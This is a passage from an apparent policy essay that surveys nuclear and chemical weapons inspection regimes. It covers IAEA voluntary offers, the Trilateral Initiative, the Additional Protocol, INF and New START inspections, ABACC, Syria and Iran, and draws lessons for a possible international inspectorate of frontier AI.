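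Baker recommends starting with an incomplete verification system whose legal powers allow governments to close the gaps quickly once they want to. The nuclear record supports this, but inspectors probably need to use a reserve power regularly on minor questions if they are to rely on it for a serious one. INFCIRC/153 contained such a power, the special inspection, but twenty years of disuse had made it highly provocative by the time the Agency tried it on North Korea.

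## Where inspection stayed voluntary or reciprocal

The NPT does not require safeguards in the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises. All five have nevertheless let IAEA inspectors into some of their civilian plants. Britain was the first, in 1978, and China the last, in 1989. These arrangements gave limited access a good opportunity to widen with practice, but it was still limited in 2024, when the Agency applied safeguards at ten facilities across the five countries.

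The legal basis is a voluntary-offer agreement. The state lists the civilian facilities it is willing to open, and the Agency chooses which to inspect. The state can later take a facility off the list or withdraw material from safeguards. Each of the five also has an Additional Protocol, but only three of the Protocols include complementary access, the right to visit places beyond the routine ones. The details below come from Hiroshima Prefecture's yearly survey of nuclear disarmament (2026).

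| State | Facilities under safeguards in 2024 | Complementary access |
|---|---|---|
| China | One power reactor, one enrichment plant | None |
| France | One fuel factory, one reprocessing plant, one enrichment plant | Limited |
| Russia | One store | None |
| United Kingdom | One enrichment plant, two stores | Limited |
| United States | One store | Similar to other countries', with a national security exclusion |

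The total for 2023 was also ten, according to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency. The IAEA's conclusions about these countries are correspondingly narrow. For 2024, it found that material in the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use "or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements", according to Hiroshima Prefecture. In any other NPT country, removing material for weapons would be a violation.

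The American Protocol grants the widest access of the five, but the United States may refuse any visit or request that would expose activities "with direct national security significance", or places and information associated with them. It decides for itself what qualifies. Managed access under an ordinary Protocol still lets inspectors do their work, whereas the United States can use its exclusion to prevent a visit altogether.

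### Why the offers stayed small

The American and British offers to accept inspection were part of the bargaining over the NPT. In the 1960s West Germany, Japan and Italy feared that inspections would slow their nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets, while American and British competitors faced no inspections. President Lyndon Johnson answered in December 1967 that the United States would open all its nuclear activities to the IAEA except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer the same week. The offers were meant to equalise the burden and set an example.

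Voluntary inspection has not equalised the burden between states with and without nuclear weapons. A Japanese fuel company gets little reassurance from seeing an American competitor on a list of facilities open to inspection if inspectors never visit. Hiroshima Prefecture notes that states without nuclear weapons still call for more safeguards in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, and that the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, asked for comprehensive safeguards there in 2025.

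The obvious explanation is that powerful governments don't like being inspected. That fits China and Russia, which have opened little, but it fits France less well. France had 17 facilities open to regular IAEA inspection in 2024, and the Agency selected three. Its inspectors made ten visits and spent 61 person-days there, not much more than the ceiling of 50 for a single reactor in a country without nuclear weapons. (Inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear safeguards system, cover all of France's civilian material as well.)

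The Agency has good reasons to limit its inspections in voluntary-offer states. A state that may lawfully make plutonium for weapons gains almost nothing by diverting it from a power station, so G, the gain from cheating in the earlier model, is close to zero and there is little to deter. An inspector's time is better spent in a country where a diversion would matter. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a new method for matching inspections to each country's possible routes to a bomb. The Agency is applying it first to states with comprehensive agreements and will consider the voluntary-offer states later.

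Safeguards under the voluntary offers have widened somewhat. Britain says that all its enrichment and reprocessing has taken place under safeguards since 1998, and its nuclear regulator counted 37 IAEA inspections in 2024. Elsewhere, safeguards had advanced because scandals exposed gaps in them and stronger governments pressed for more, but neither happened with the voluntary offers.

### The Trilateral Initiative

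Inspecting surplus weapon material would reveal more about a nuclear-weapon state than inspecting its power stations. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia had far more plutonium and highly enriched uranium than they needed. In the 1990s, the United States put about 12 tonnes of its surplus under IAEA safeguards. That material was in forms that revealed no weapon secrets, but much of the rest was still in weapon components.

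The Agency normally measures exactly how much material is present and what it consists of, but for a weapon component those facts are secret. In September 1996, according to *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years at the U.S.-RF-IAEA Trilateral Initiative* (Nicholas, 2023), the American energy secretary, the Russian atomic energy minister and Hans Blix launched a joint effort to solve this problem.

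Their experts developed a way to answer a few agreed questions without showing the measurements:

1. The host puts a sealed container into a shielded chamber with neutron and gamma-ray detectors.
2. A computer inside the shielding checks whether the container holds plutonium, whether its isotopes are in the proportions used for weapons, and whether there is more than an agreed minimum amount.
3. The inspectors see only a green or red light for each question.

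Engineers call the shielding and computer an information barrier. Getting both sides to trust it is hard. The host worries that it will leak secrets, while the inspectors worry that someone has built it to show green regardless of what is inside. Both therefore have to examine the equipment before use, and the host can't let the inspectors examine it freely once it has measured something secret.

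Lawyers drafted a Model Verification Agreement for the Trilateral Initiative. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the two governments would have submitted material irreversibly and for an indefinite period. The draft was much stronger on this point than a voluntary-offer agreement, which lets the host take material back.

The three parties held 98 joint events in six years and made substantial progress on the verification arrangements and technology, according to a conference paper, *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014). They ended the work in 2002, and neither country ever submitted material under the system.

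Part of the reason was that no government had promised to put material under inspection. The Initiative set no target for how much would be inspected and only offered a framework that a willing government could use. By 2002 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin, the presidents whose commitments had started it, had left office, and their successors were less interested in it.

The Trilateral Initiative had no fixed quantity, delivery schedule or paying customer, whereas another deal from the same period had all three. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from weapons into reactor fuel and sold it to the United States. Each country monitored the other's part of the work, and they completed the programme in 2013. At one point the fuel supplied nearly a tenth of American electricity. The work was also technically easier than the Trilateral Initiative's, because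 dilution removes the material's secret characteristics as well as the danger it poses.

Shea and Rockwood argue that the model agreement could still serve as the basis for new agreements between the IAEA and nuclear-weapon states, and they are probably right. The information barrier would also be useful to someone designing an inspectorate for other secret technology. But the failure in 2002 was political, and more engineering would not have fixed it.

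### Who has refused the Additional Protocol

Among states without nuclear weapons, voluntary access has spread much further. No state had an Additional Protocol in force before 1997. By June 2025, the IAEA counted 144 states with one. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) records that Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, which brings the total to 146. This growth is probably the best evidence that an optional inspection right can become normal without orders from the Security Council.

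Several states with significant nuclear industries or ambitions remain outside the Protocol. Brazil calls it a voluntary measure and a sovereign decision. Brazil also points out that the NPT members' 2010 action plan envisaged applying it universally only after nuclear weapons were completely eliminated. Hiroshima Prefecture quotes these arguments and similar ones from Iran, which applied the Protocol for a time and then stopped. Russia values the Protocol but also insists that joining is a choice.

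Commercial and military secrecy probably matters to Brazil as well, since it has its own centrifuge design and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. Argentina has also stayed out, and either country would find it hard to accept the Protocol without the other. Egypt objects to taking on more duties while Israel remains outside the NPT. Algeria signed a Protocol in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024).

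Some of this resistance is principled, since states without nuclear weapons already accept inspections that the nuclear-weapon states do not, and the Protocol widens the difference. The argument's weakness is that inspections mostly benefit the neighbours of a state that might cheat. Brazil's complaint about American warheads may be fair, but it doesn't reassure Argentina about Brazil's own nuclear programme.

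Even small improvements can take decades when each state has to agree separately. Many countries with little or no nuclear material have a small quantities protocol, which suspends most ordinary safeguards. The original version also suspended the IAEA's right to carry out verification, and in 2005 the Board of Governors decided to replace it. Twenty years later, 13 states still had the old version in operation, most of them with nothing to hide and little to gain from the change. The IAEA says it can no longer draw any safeguards conclusion about these 13 states.

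Saudi Arabia gave up its small quantities protocol during the year to June 2025, which brought its comprehensive safeguards agreement into full operation. It has not accepted the Additional Protocol. In July 2026 it announced a nuclear cooperation deal with the United States that does not bar it from enriching uranium. Reuters' *UN nuclear watchdog chief* describes the inspection terms the two governments sent to the Agency. Inspectors would give two hours' notice of a visit if they were already at a site and 24 hours' notice otherwise, as under the Additional Protocol. However, they could visit only declared sites. Saudi Arabia would promise to enrich and reprocess only at those sites.

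This gives inspectors more access than a comprehensive agreement alone, but it does not let them look for a secret plant on short notice, the gap that mattered most in Iraq. Rafael Grossi called the outcome "very satisfactory", and diplomats said the Board approved the text. Reuters notes that he is running for UN Secretary-General and cannot win if any of the five permanent members vetoes him. One can argue that partial access is better than none, and Gulf News reports that Saudi Arabia has voluntarily accepted additional measures. But the United States, the Protocol's leading sponsor in the 1990s, has now helped a state considering enrichment obtain different terms, and other governments may ask for the same.

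### Inspectors in each other's missile bases

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted very intrusive inspections from each other, although both were permanent members of the Security Council and would never have let it order inspections of their weapons.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991, with inspectors watching. Each side could also make up to 185 short-notice visits to the other's listed sites over 13 years, with 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. American inspectors lived outside the gate of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, because the factory made a permitted missile that was easy to confuse with a banned one. Soviet inspectors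 had a similar post in Utah.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each under the treaty's counting rules. Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the host opened it, with covers over the warheads to hide their design. The inspectors counted the covered objects. They checked only one missile, but the host didn't know in advance which one they would choose, so it risked being caught if it made a false declaration about any of them.

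Neither treaty gave the Security Council or an international agency any part in enforcement. A joint commission discussed complaints, and a dissatisfied party could withdraw after giving notice. Each government kept admitting inspectors because it wanted to inspect the other's bases.

A simple model shows when that is enough. Let V be the yearly value to one side of inspecting the other, and C the yearly cost of being inspected itself, including any secrets it loses. Let d be the weight it gives next year compared with this one, between 0 and 1. If access continues indefinitely, its value is

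(V − C) / (1 − d)

Suppose that a side closes its own bases, gets one last year of inspecting the other's, and then loses access. It receives V once. Keeping the bases open is better when (V − C) / (1 − d) > V, which simplifies to

d × V > C

If V is 10, d has to exceed 0.6 when C is 6 and 0.9 when C is 9. A government that expects the treaty to end soon gives less weight to future inspections, so d falls. If the other side retaliates at once, a government that refuses inspection doesn't get a year of inspecting without being inspected, and access continues as long as V exceeds C. The model covers only open refusal. To deter secret cheating, inspectors also need a reasonable chance of finding it.

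The end of New START largely fits this model. The two countries had carried out 328 inspections when they paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume in August 2022, Russia refused, complaining that Western sanctions and visa rules kept its own inspectors from travelling. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said it was absurd to admit Americans to bases that Ukraine was attacking with Western help, so from his point of view C had risen sharply.

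The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications. It had no better option, since a Council resolution against Russia was impossible and a military response would have been reckless. By early 2025 American officials could say only that Russia had probably been near the warhead limit during 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered in 2025 to observe the numerical limits for another year, but his offer did not include inspections.

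The INF Treaty had no end date, but its inspections stopped in 2001, after the 13 years the text allowed. When the United States later accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, it had no right to send inspectors. Russia displayed the missile's launch canister in January 2019, but the United States dismissed this because the canister's length could not prove the missile's range. The United States left the treaty that August.

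Reciprocity produced decades of useful inspections, so Security Council support is not always necessary. The evidence better supports ElBaradei's first prerequisite, legal authority. Both treaties gave inspectors precise rights, including what they could carry and which objects the host could cover, and the inspectors left when those rights lapsed.

### Brazil and Argentina

Brazil and Argentina used the same principle to build a permanent inspectorate. Both had military governments in the 1970s, both developed enrichment in secret, and neither belonged to the NPT. Their civilian presidents began inviting each other to their enrichment plants in 1987. In 1991 the two countries agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

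The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. Many of them work in their own country's nuclear industry, so they understand the plants they inspect. If one country seriously breaks the agreement, the other may suspend or end it, notifying the UN and the Organization of American States.

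This arrangement expanded in steps, each of which made the next less alarming. The presidential visits led to regular inspections, and then to an agreement that brought in the IAEA and took effect in 1994. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The arrangement did not expand to include the Additional Protocol, however. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group wrote its export rules to let a regional system like ABACC substitute for the Protocol, at least temporarily, which removed one reason to accept it.

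ABACC is a less demanding test of reciprocal inspection than New START. Brazil and Argentina had not fought a war with each other since the 1850s, and both new civilian governments wanted to control their own armed forces and save money. ABACC is not publicly known to have caught either country diverting material, so nobody knows how it would handle a diversion. It also no longer works entirely without the Security Council, because the agreement with the IAEA lets the IAEA's Board refer a violation to the Council.

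Unlike New START, ABACC has a standing staff and an outside partner, the IAEA. If Brazil excluded Argentine inspectors, the IAEA would still have its own legal right to inspect. When Russia suspended New START, the United States lost its inspections and most of its treaty data at once.

### When the inspected states hold the veto

An inspectorate for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would do much of its work in the United States and China. Both can veto Security Council action, so the Council could not realistically threaten either country for refusing inspectors, and a legal duty to admit them would need some other support.

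Voluntary offers would be the easiest arrangement to obtain but a poor model for AI. The nuclear system could tolerate light inspection of the five nuclear-weapon states because its main purpose was to stop other countries from getting the bomb. An AI inspectorate that inspected as lightly would miss many of the systems it was meant to check. A national security exclusion could also remove much more from inspection than it does in the nuclear field, where civilian fuel plants and weapon factories are usually separate. A company may sell the same AI model to a bank and an army, and its government could then exempt the model altogether.

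Reciprocal access is more promising, because each government probably wants very much to know what the other's companies are building. It would still be hard to arrange, since China has never accepted foreign inspections of its nuclear arsenal. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control, quoted by Hiroshima Prefecture, says states should practice transparency voluntarily and according to national conditions, and gives priority to openness about intentions. The exchange might also be uneven, because a country that is behind has more to learn from a visit. The leading country may decide that the secrets it would lose matter more than anything it would see.

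Other countries would have an interest in the results but no comparable access to offer in return. A joint body with its own staff could share its findings with them, as the IAEA does. It could also keep inspecting one country for a while after the other had suspended inspections, although the first country's government would be under heavy pressure to suspend them too.

After a suspension, each side would have to rely on what it could see from outside. American satellites can still count Russian missile silos, but not the warheads on a missile. They could also find a large data centre quite easily, but could not show what its computers were training.

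## Syria: nuclear and chemical inspectors before a divided Council

Two inspectorates found that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria had broken its weapons commitments, and both faced a Security Council in which Russia protected Assad. By July 2012 Russia and China had blocked three resolutions on Syria's civil war, as a British ambassador complained in a debate recorded by the United Nations.

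The nuclear and chemical cases had very different results. The IAEA reported a secret reactor to the Council in 2011, and the Council took no action. In 2013 the same five permanent members voted to rid Syria of chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors went in, and foreign ships carried away most of a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes.

### The building at Dair Alzour

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at Dair Alzour, in the desert of eastern Syria. Syria had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol in force, and it had never declared the building to the IAEA. The United States waited until April 2008 to brief the IAEA, alleging that North Korea had helped Syria build a reactor there and that the reactor was not yet running.

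The alleged design was the same type as the small reactor at Yongbyon, with a heat output of about 25 megawatts and no means of generating electricity. As a rule of thumb, such a reactor makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. If it ran for 300 days a year, it would produce

25 × 300 × 0.9 g ≈ 6.8 kg of plutonium a year

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb.

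Inspectors visited the site once, in June 2008. By then Syria had salvaged equipment from the ruins, demolished what remained and buried it. The IAEA Director General's 2011 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic*, describes what the inspectors could still learn.

Their samples contained graphite, stainless steel and a significant number of particles of natural uranium that someone had chemically processed. Syria said the uranium came from the Israeli missiles. The Agency thought this unlikely because of the particles' shape and the way they were spread over the site. (Uranium munitions also normally use depleted uranium, which has a different mix of isotopes.)

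The plumbing was at least as revealing, because it matched what a reactor's cooling system would need. Before the bombing, pumps on the river could feed the building, and another pipe ran from the building back to the river. Syria said that the building had a missile-related purpose and that the pumps supplied a water treatment plant about five kilometres away. But Syria connected the pumps to that plant only after the bombing, when it also removed sections of the return pipe.

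In May 2011 the Agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. It based this conclusion mostly on satellite images, other governments' photographs and one visit to a cleared site.

### The special inspection nobody requested

After June 2008 Syria refused to have any substantive discussion about Dair Alzour. The Agency wanted to see the debris, the salvaged equipment and three other places that might have been connected with the reactor. Syria replied that all of these were military and had nothing to do with its safeguards agreement. The Agency answered, as it had to North Korea, that military sites were not exempt.

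Syria was more cooperative about a smaller problem, where the truth was evidently not very damaging. Inspectors had found unexplained uranium particles at a research reactor near Damascus, and Syria's first explanations did not fit the samples. In April 2011 Syria finally let inspectors visit a plant at Homs. Their results were consistent with Syria's latest account, and the Agency moved the matter to routine safeguards.

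The Agency could still have requested a special inspection, as it had in Romania and North Korea. Washington urged Director General Yukiya Amano to request one in Syria, but he did not, according to *The IAEA and Syria*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (Hibbs, 2011).

Crail's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* quotes two former heads of the Agency's safeguards department who thought a request would have helped. Olli Heinonen, who led the Syrian investigation until August 2010, called it "a logical step" and said the case would have been clearer if the Secretariat had used all its powers. Bruno Pellaud said a Syrian refusal would have given the later referral much more substance.

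I find it hard to see what the Agency was saving the power for. Using it carried a risk, because Syria would almost certainly have refused, and if the Council had then ignored the refusal, other governments would have learned that they could refuse too. But by 2011 Syria had already been turning down ordinary requests for three years without consequence.

### Referral and silence

On 9 June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance and referred it to the Council by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions and one member absent. China and Russia voted against. Brazil, India and South Africa, then members of the Security Council, abstained.

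The resolution, published as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), is based on Syria's failure to declare a reactor it had built and to supply the reactor's design. This was a breach even if no nuclear material was present, because Syria had a duty to report new plants early. The Board also called on Syria to bring an Additional Protocol into force and to act as if it already had one.

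Some governments that abstained told Crail that "very likely" was too weak a basis for a referral. Hibbs reports that the Agency had told them in May that its experts were virtually certain, and that cautious lawyers had added the qualification. If the standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, as Carlson argues, "very likely" is more than enough. Hibbs thought the deeper problem was that many developing countries no longer trusted the Agency's staff on verification. Diplomats from abstaining countries also told Crail that they were uneasy about the Agency's reliance on other governments' intelligence.

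Russia had a different objection, that the building no longer existed and so could not threaten international peace. China called the referral "unnecessary", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Divided IAEA sends Syria to UN Security Council*.

An IAEA official briefed the Council in private on 14 July. The day before, Security Council Report's *Briefing by the IAEA* (2011) predicted that little would follow. Members were already deadlocked over Assad's crackdown on protesters, and some who were critical of Syria's nuclear record wanted to keep the two subjects apart. A Russian diplomat told Lee (*After UN's Nuclear Meeting on Syria, Russia Calls It History*, 2011) that the Council was for dealing with threats to peace, "not for history". The Council adopted neither a resolution nor a statement.

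Israel's attack had weakened the inspectors' case by destroying much of the evidence before they could see it and by giving Russia a respectable reason not to act. But Russia's argument did not account for the fuel that a reactor close to completion would need. In 2011 nobody at the IAEA knew whether Syria had any or where it was.

### A bargain between Washington and Moscow

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, according to The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). President Barack Obama threatened air strikes. On 14 September the American and Russian foreign ministers, John Kerry and Sergei Lavrov, instead agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

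The OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, approved an accelerated timetable on 27 September. Later that day the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which made the timetable binding. Syria had to give inspectors immediate and unfettered access to any site, and to any person the OPCW had grounds to think important. This was close to what the Security Council had demanded of Iraq, and far more than the Convention's routine inspections allow.

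The Council was less specific about the penalty. It decided that it would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria failed to comply or if anyone in the country used chemical weapons, but imposing them would require another resolution, which Russia could veto.

Syria's chemical disarmament went ahead during its civil war. Danish and Norwegian cargo ships collected the chemicals at the port of Latakia, and their escorts included Chinese and Russian warships. The last load left on 23 June 2014. An American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised about 600 tonnes at sea, nearly all of it an ingredient of sarin. Plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States destroyed most of the rest. In January 2016 the OPCW announced that the whole declared stockpile had been destroyed.

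The threat of American force partly explains why the Council united in 2013 after doing nothing in 2011, though the threat was less certain than it looked. Britain's parliament had voted against joining a strike, and Obama was struggling to win over Congress. Russia also stood to gain, because the plan spared its ally an attack and made Moscow an equal partner in the solution. Assad gave up weapons he had used against his own people but kept his army, his air force and the presidency. Nobody had offered Russia or Syria anything comparable for an honest account of Dair Alzour.

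### What Syria left out

The OPCW could destroy only what Syria declared or what inspectors found. In 2014 it set up a team to check the declaration, which Syria then amended many times. By late 2024 the team had raised 26 issues, 19 of which were still open. Syria had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW had reason to suspect about 100 more, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

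Chlorine was a separate problem because it has many ordinary uses, such as treating water, and nobody expected Syria to hand over its supply. But using it as a weapon is illegal, and reports of chlorine attacks began to arrive while the ships were still loading Syria's declared chemicals.

An OPCW fact-finding mission could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but its mandate did not let it say who. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia voting in favour, adopted Resolution 2235, which created the UN-OPCW Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible.

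The team blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, which killed more than 80 people. It blamed the Islamic State group for two attacks with mustard agent.

The sarin finding drew on evidence from the earlier disarmament work, for which Syria had granted access. While removing the stockpile, the OPCW had kept samples of the Syrian sarin ingredient. Laboratories found the same chemical markers in samples from Khan Shaykhun, which tied the sarin to Syria's production method. The match also suggested that Syria had kept some of the ingredient back or made more.

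Russia rejected the finding, complaining that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on samples whose handling they could not fully trace. The investigators had not visited because they judged the trip too dangerous, though a visit would have strengthened their case. But Russia had voted against renewing the team two days before the report came out, so it had probably already decided its position.

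| Date | Body | Proposal | For–against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | IAEA Board | Refer Syria to the Security Council | 17–6 | Adopted |
| September 2013 | Security Council | Resolution 2118 on chemical disarmament | 15–0 | Adopted |
| August 2015 | Security Council | Resolution 2235, creating the joint team | 15–0 | Adopted |
| February 2017 | Security Council | Sanctions for chemical attacks | 9–3 | Vetoed by Russia and China |
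| 24 October 2017 | Security Council | Renew the joint team for a year | 11–2 | Vetoed by Russia |
| 16 November 2017 | Security Council | Renew the joint team for a year | 11–2 | Vetoed by Russia |
| 17 November 2017 | Security Council | Extend the joint team for 30 days | 12–2 | Vetoed by Russia |
| June 2018 | OPCW Conference | Let the OPCW identify perpetrators | 82–24 | Adopted |
| April 2021 | OPCW Conference | Suspend some of Syria's rights | 87–15 | Adopted |

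The joint team's mandate lasted a year at a time, so Russia could end it by vetoing its renewal, as it later did with the mandate of the experts monitoring sanctions on North Korea.

### OPCW members go around the veto

Britain took the question to the OPCW's Conference, where every member has one vote and nobody has a veto. If the Conference can't reach consensus on a matter of substance, a proposal needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, not counting abstentions. In June 2018, 24 members opposed Britain's proposal, so it needed 48 votes in favour and received 82.

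The decision required the OPCW's staff to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, and they set up the Investigation and Identification Team to do it. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame, and that the members were rewriting the Convention without following its amendment procedure. The argument has some merit, because the Convention does not mention such a team. However, the Convention allows the Conference to take the measures needed to ensure compliance, and it would be odd if members could respond to a violation but not ask who had committed it.

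In April 2020 the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once at Ltamenah in March 2017. A year later it attributed another chlorine attack, at Saraqib, to the air force. Syria refused to work with the team, so the investigators relied on interviews, samples, remains of munitions and satellite images.

The members had given the staff a new question to answer but no new means of gaining access to Syria. A majority can tell an organisation's own employees what to investigate and publish, but inspecting a foreign air base requires either the host's consent or someone able to compel access.

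The penalties were limited too. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Executive Council and to hold office in the OPCW, the first time it had done this to any member. Syria remained bound by all its duties under the Convention. In 2023 the Conference recommended that governments do more to keep relevant chemicals and equipment from reaching Syria, but only the Security Council could have made such measures binding on all states.

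Assad probably cared little about votes in The Hague. The United States punished his government more severely by bombing Syrian targets, alone in April 2017 and with Britain and France in April 2018, both times without the Council's approval. Unlike the bombing of Iraq in 1998, these strikes did not end the inspections. A fact-finding team reached Damascus during the 2018 strikes and entered Douma, the scene of the latest chemical attack, a week later.

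### Challenge inspections

The Convention contains a power that looks stronger than anything in the nuclear system. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The steps are roughly these:

1. The requesting state names the place and explains its concern.
2. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes three-quarters of all its members, or 31 out of 41. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead.
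3. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land.
4. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of landing and let them in within 108 hours.

An IAEA special inspection needs the host's agreement, whereas a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless a large majority stops it. Its weak point is timing, because the host may have five days between the notice and the inspectors' entry to the site. The host must start recording vehicles leaving the site within 12 hours of the team's arrival. That helps, but the Iraqis needed less than three days to empty a camp of calutron parts. The host can also use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

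No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, partly because a request amounts to a public accusation and the accused can respond with a request of its own. The requesting state may have to reveal intelligence, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim to have been cleared. The Executive Council can also make a state pay for a request it considers abusive. When Britain accused Russia of the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, it asked the OPCW to test samples in England and did not demand an inspection in Russia.

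In Syria there were more specific reasons not to request a challenge inspection. Resolution 2118 already gave inspectors the right to go anywhere, so a challenge inspection would have added little legal authority. It also would not have made the roads safer. In May 2014 attackers hit a fact-finding team's convoy with a roadside bomb and gunfire. Western governments suspected dozens of places, and they would have risked their credibility on finding something in a particular building on a particular day.

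The power to call a challenge inspection may deter some violations just by existing, though there is no good way to tell. But a first challenge inspection after nearly thirty years would be a major diplomatic event, as the special inspection in North Korea was. AI proposals that borrow from the OPCW should take this into account.

### What inspectors saw after Assad

In 2024, before rebels overthrew it that December, Assad's government let the IAEA visit the three sites it had kept closed since 2008. Samples from one site contained uranium particles, some of which were consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide (Arms Control Today, 2025). That conversion is an early step in making reactor fuel. In June 2025 the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, granted inspectors unrestricted access.

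On 17 July 2026 Syria wrote to the Agency about a site it had never declared. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Rafael Grossi went there in August at the government's invitation. The inspectors saw 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past* (2026). The reactor at Yongbyon holds about 50 tonnes, so Syria had apparently made a full load of fuel.

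Russia's claim in 2011 that the matter was history was therefore only partly right, because the fuel remained after the reactor was gone. The fuel was a large quantity of undeclared nuclear material, which safeguards are supposed to find. It did not create an emergency, since fuel rods are of little use for a bomb without a reactor to put them in.

A special inspection probably would not have found it directly, since the Agency did not know about the storage site. But the particles the Agency collected in 2024 might well have been there in 2008, and finding them then would have provided evidence of a fuel programme while the Council was still deciding whether to act.

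Israeli officials said their forces bombed the entrances to a secret nuclear store soon after Assad fell, according to Ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria*. Ynet suggests this may be the site Syria disclosed, though the IAEA has not said so. If so, Israel knew about the store more than a year and a half before Syria told the inspectors. Israel wanted the uranium out of the country, but it remains in Syria under IAEA seals and surveillance.

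On 9 September 2026 the Board ended its finding of non-compliance without objection. Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* reports that the Agency still described the bombed building as "very likely" a reactor, wording that several governments had found too weak in 2011. The evidence for that description was much stronger by 2026, but it also helped that Syria now wanted the case closed and that four Arab states had proposed the resolution.

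The chemical inspectors gained access for the same reason. They now have a permanent presence in Syria, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. In July the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights. It did so by consensus, according to the Syrian state news agency's report *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026).

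Neither the referral nor the suspension changed Assad's conduct, and it took a civil war to remove him. Both decisions became useful after he fell. They were still in force, so a new government that wanted sanctions lifted and normal relations with the West had a formal charge to clear and a list of questions to answer. Syria was also still bound by its safeguards agreement and the Convention, so inspectors could start work without waiting for a new mandate.

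## Iran, 2002–2026: access granted, withdrawn and referred to the Council

Iran, like Syria, has stayed in the NPT throughout its dispute with the IAEA, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement has been in force since 1974. Since 2003 it has twice granted inspectors the wider rights of the Additional Protocol and twice withdrawn them. Support in the Security Council has also varied. All five permanent members voted for sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, but in 2026 they could not agree on whether those sanctions were still in force. Iran is one of the few cases in which we can see inspectors' access and Council support change separately.

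### Voluntary access, 2003–2006

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Not disclosing Natanz was probably legal, because Iran still followed the old 180-day rule on new plants. It was the only country with significant nuclear activities that did, and it accepted the stricter rule in February 2003.

Iran had broken other rules, though. In 1991 it had imported 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium without telling the Agency, and it had tested centrifuges with uranium at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Inspectors asked to take samples there, but Iran kept them waiting until August 2003 and renovated the building in the meantime. Their samples still contained particles of enriched uranium.

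The Board of Governors gave Iran until the end of October to explain its nuclear activities. Ten days before the deadline, the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany flew to Tehran, and Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol. It signed in December and applied the Protocol voluntarily, without ratifying it. The Europeans offered cooperation and kept the case away from the Security Council. The United States had just overthrown the government of neighboring Iraq, which presumably made Iran more willing to agree.

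The IAEA and Western governments believe Iran had an organised nuclear weapons programme until that same year, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran denies ever having had one.

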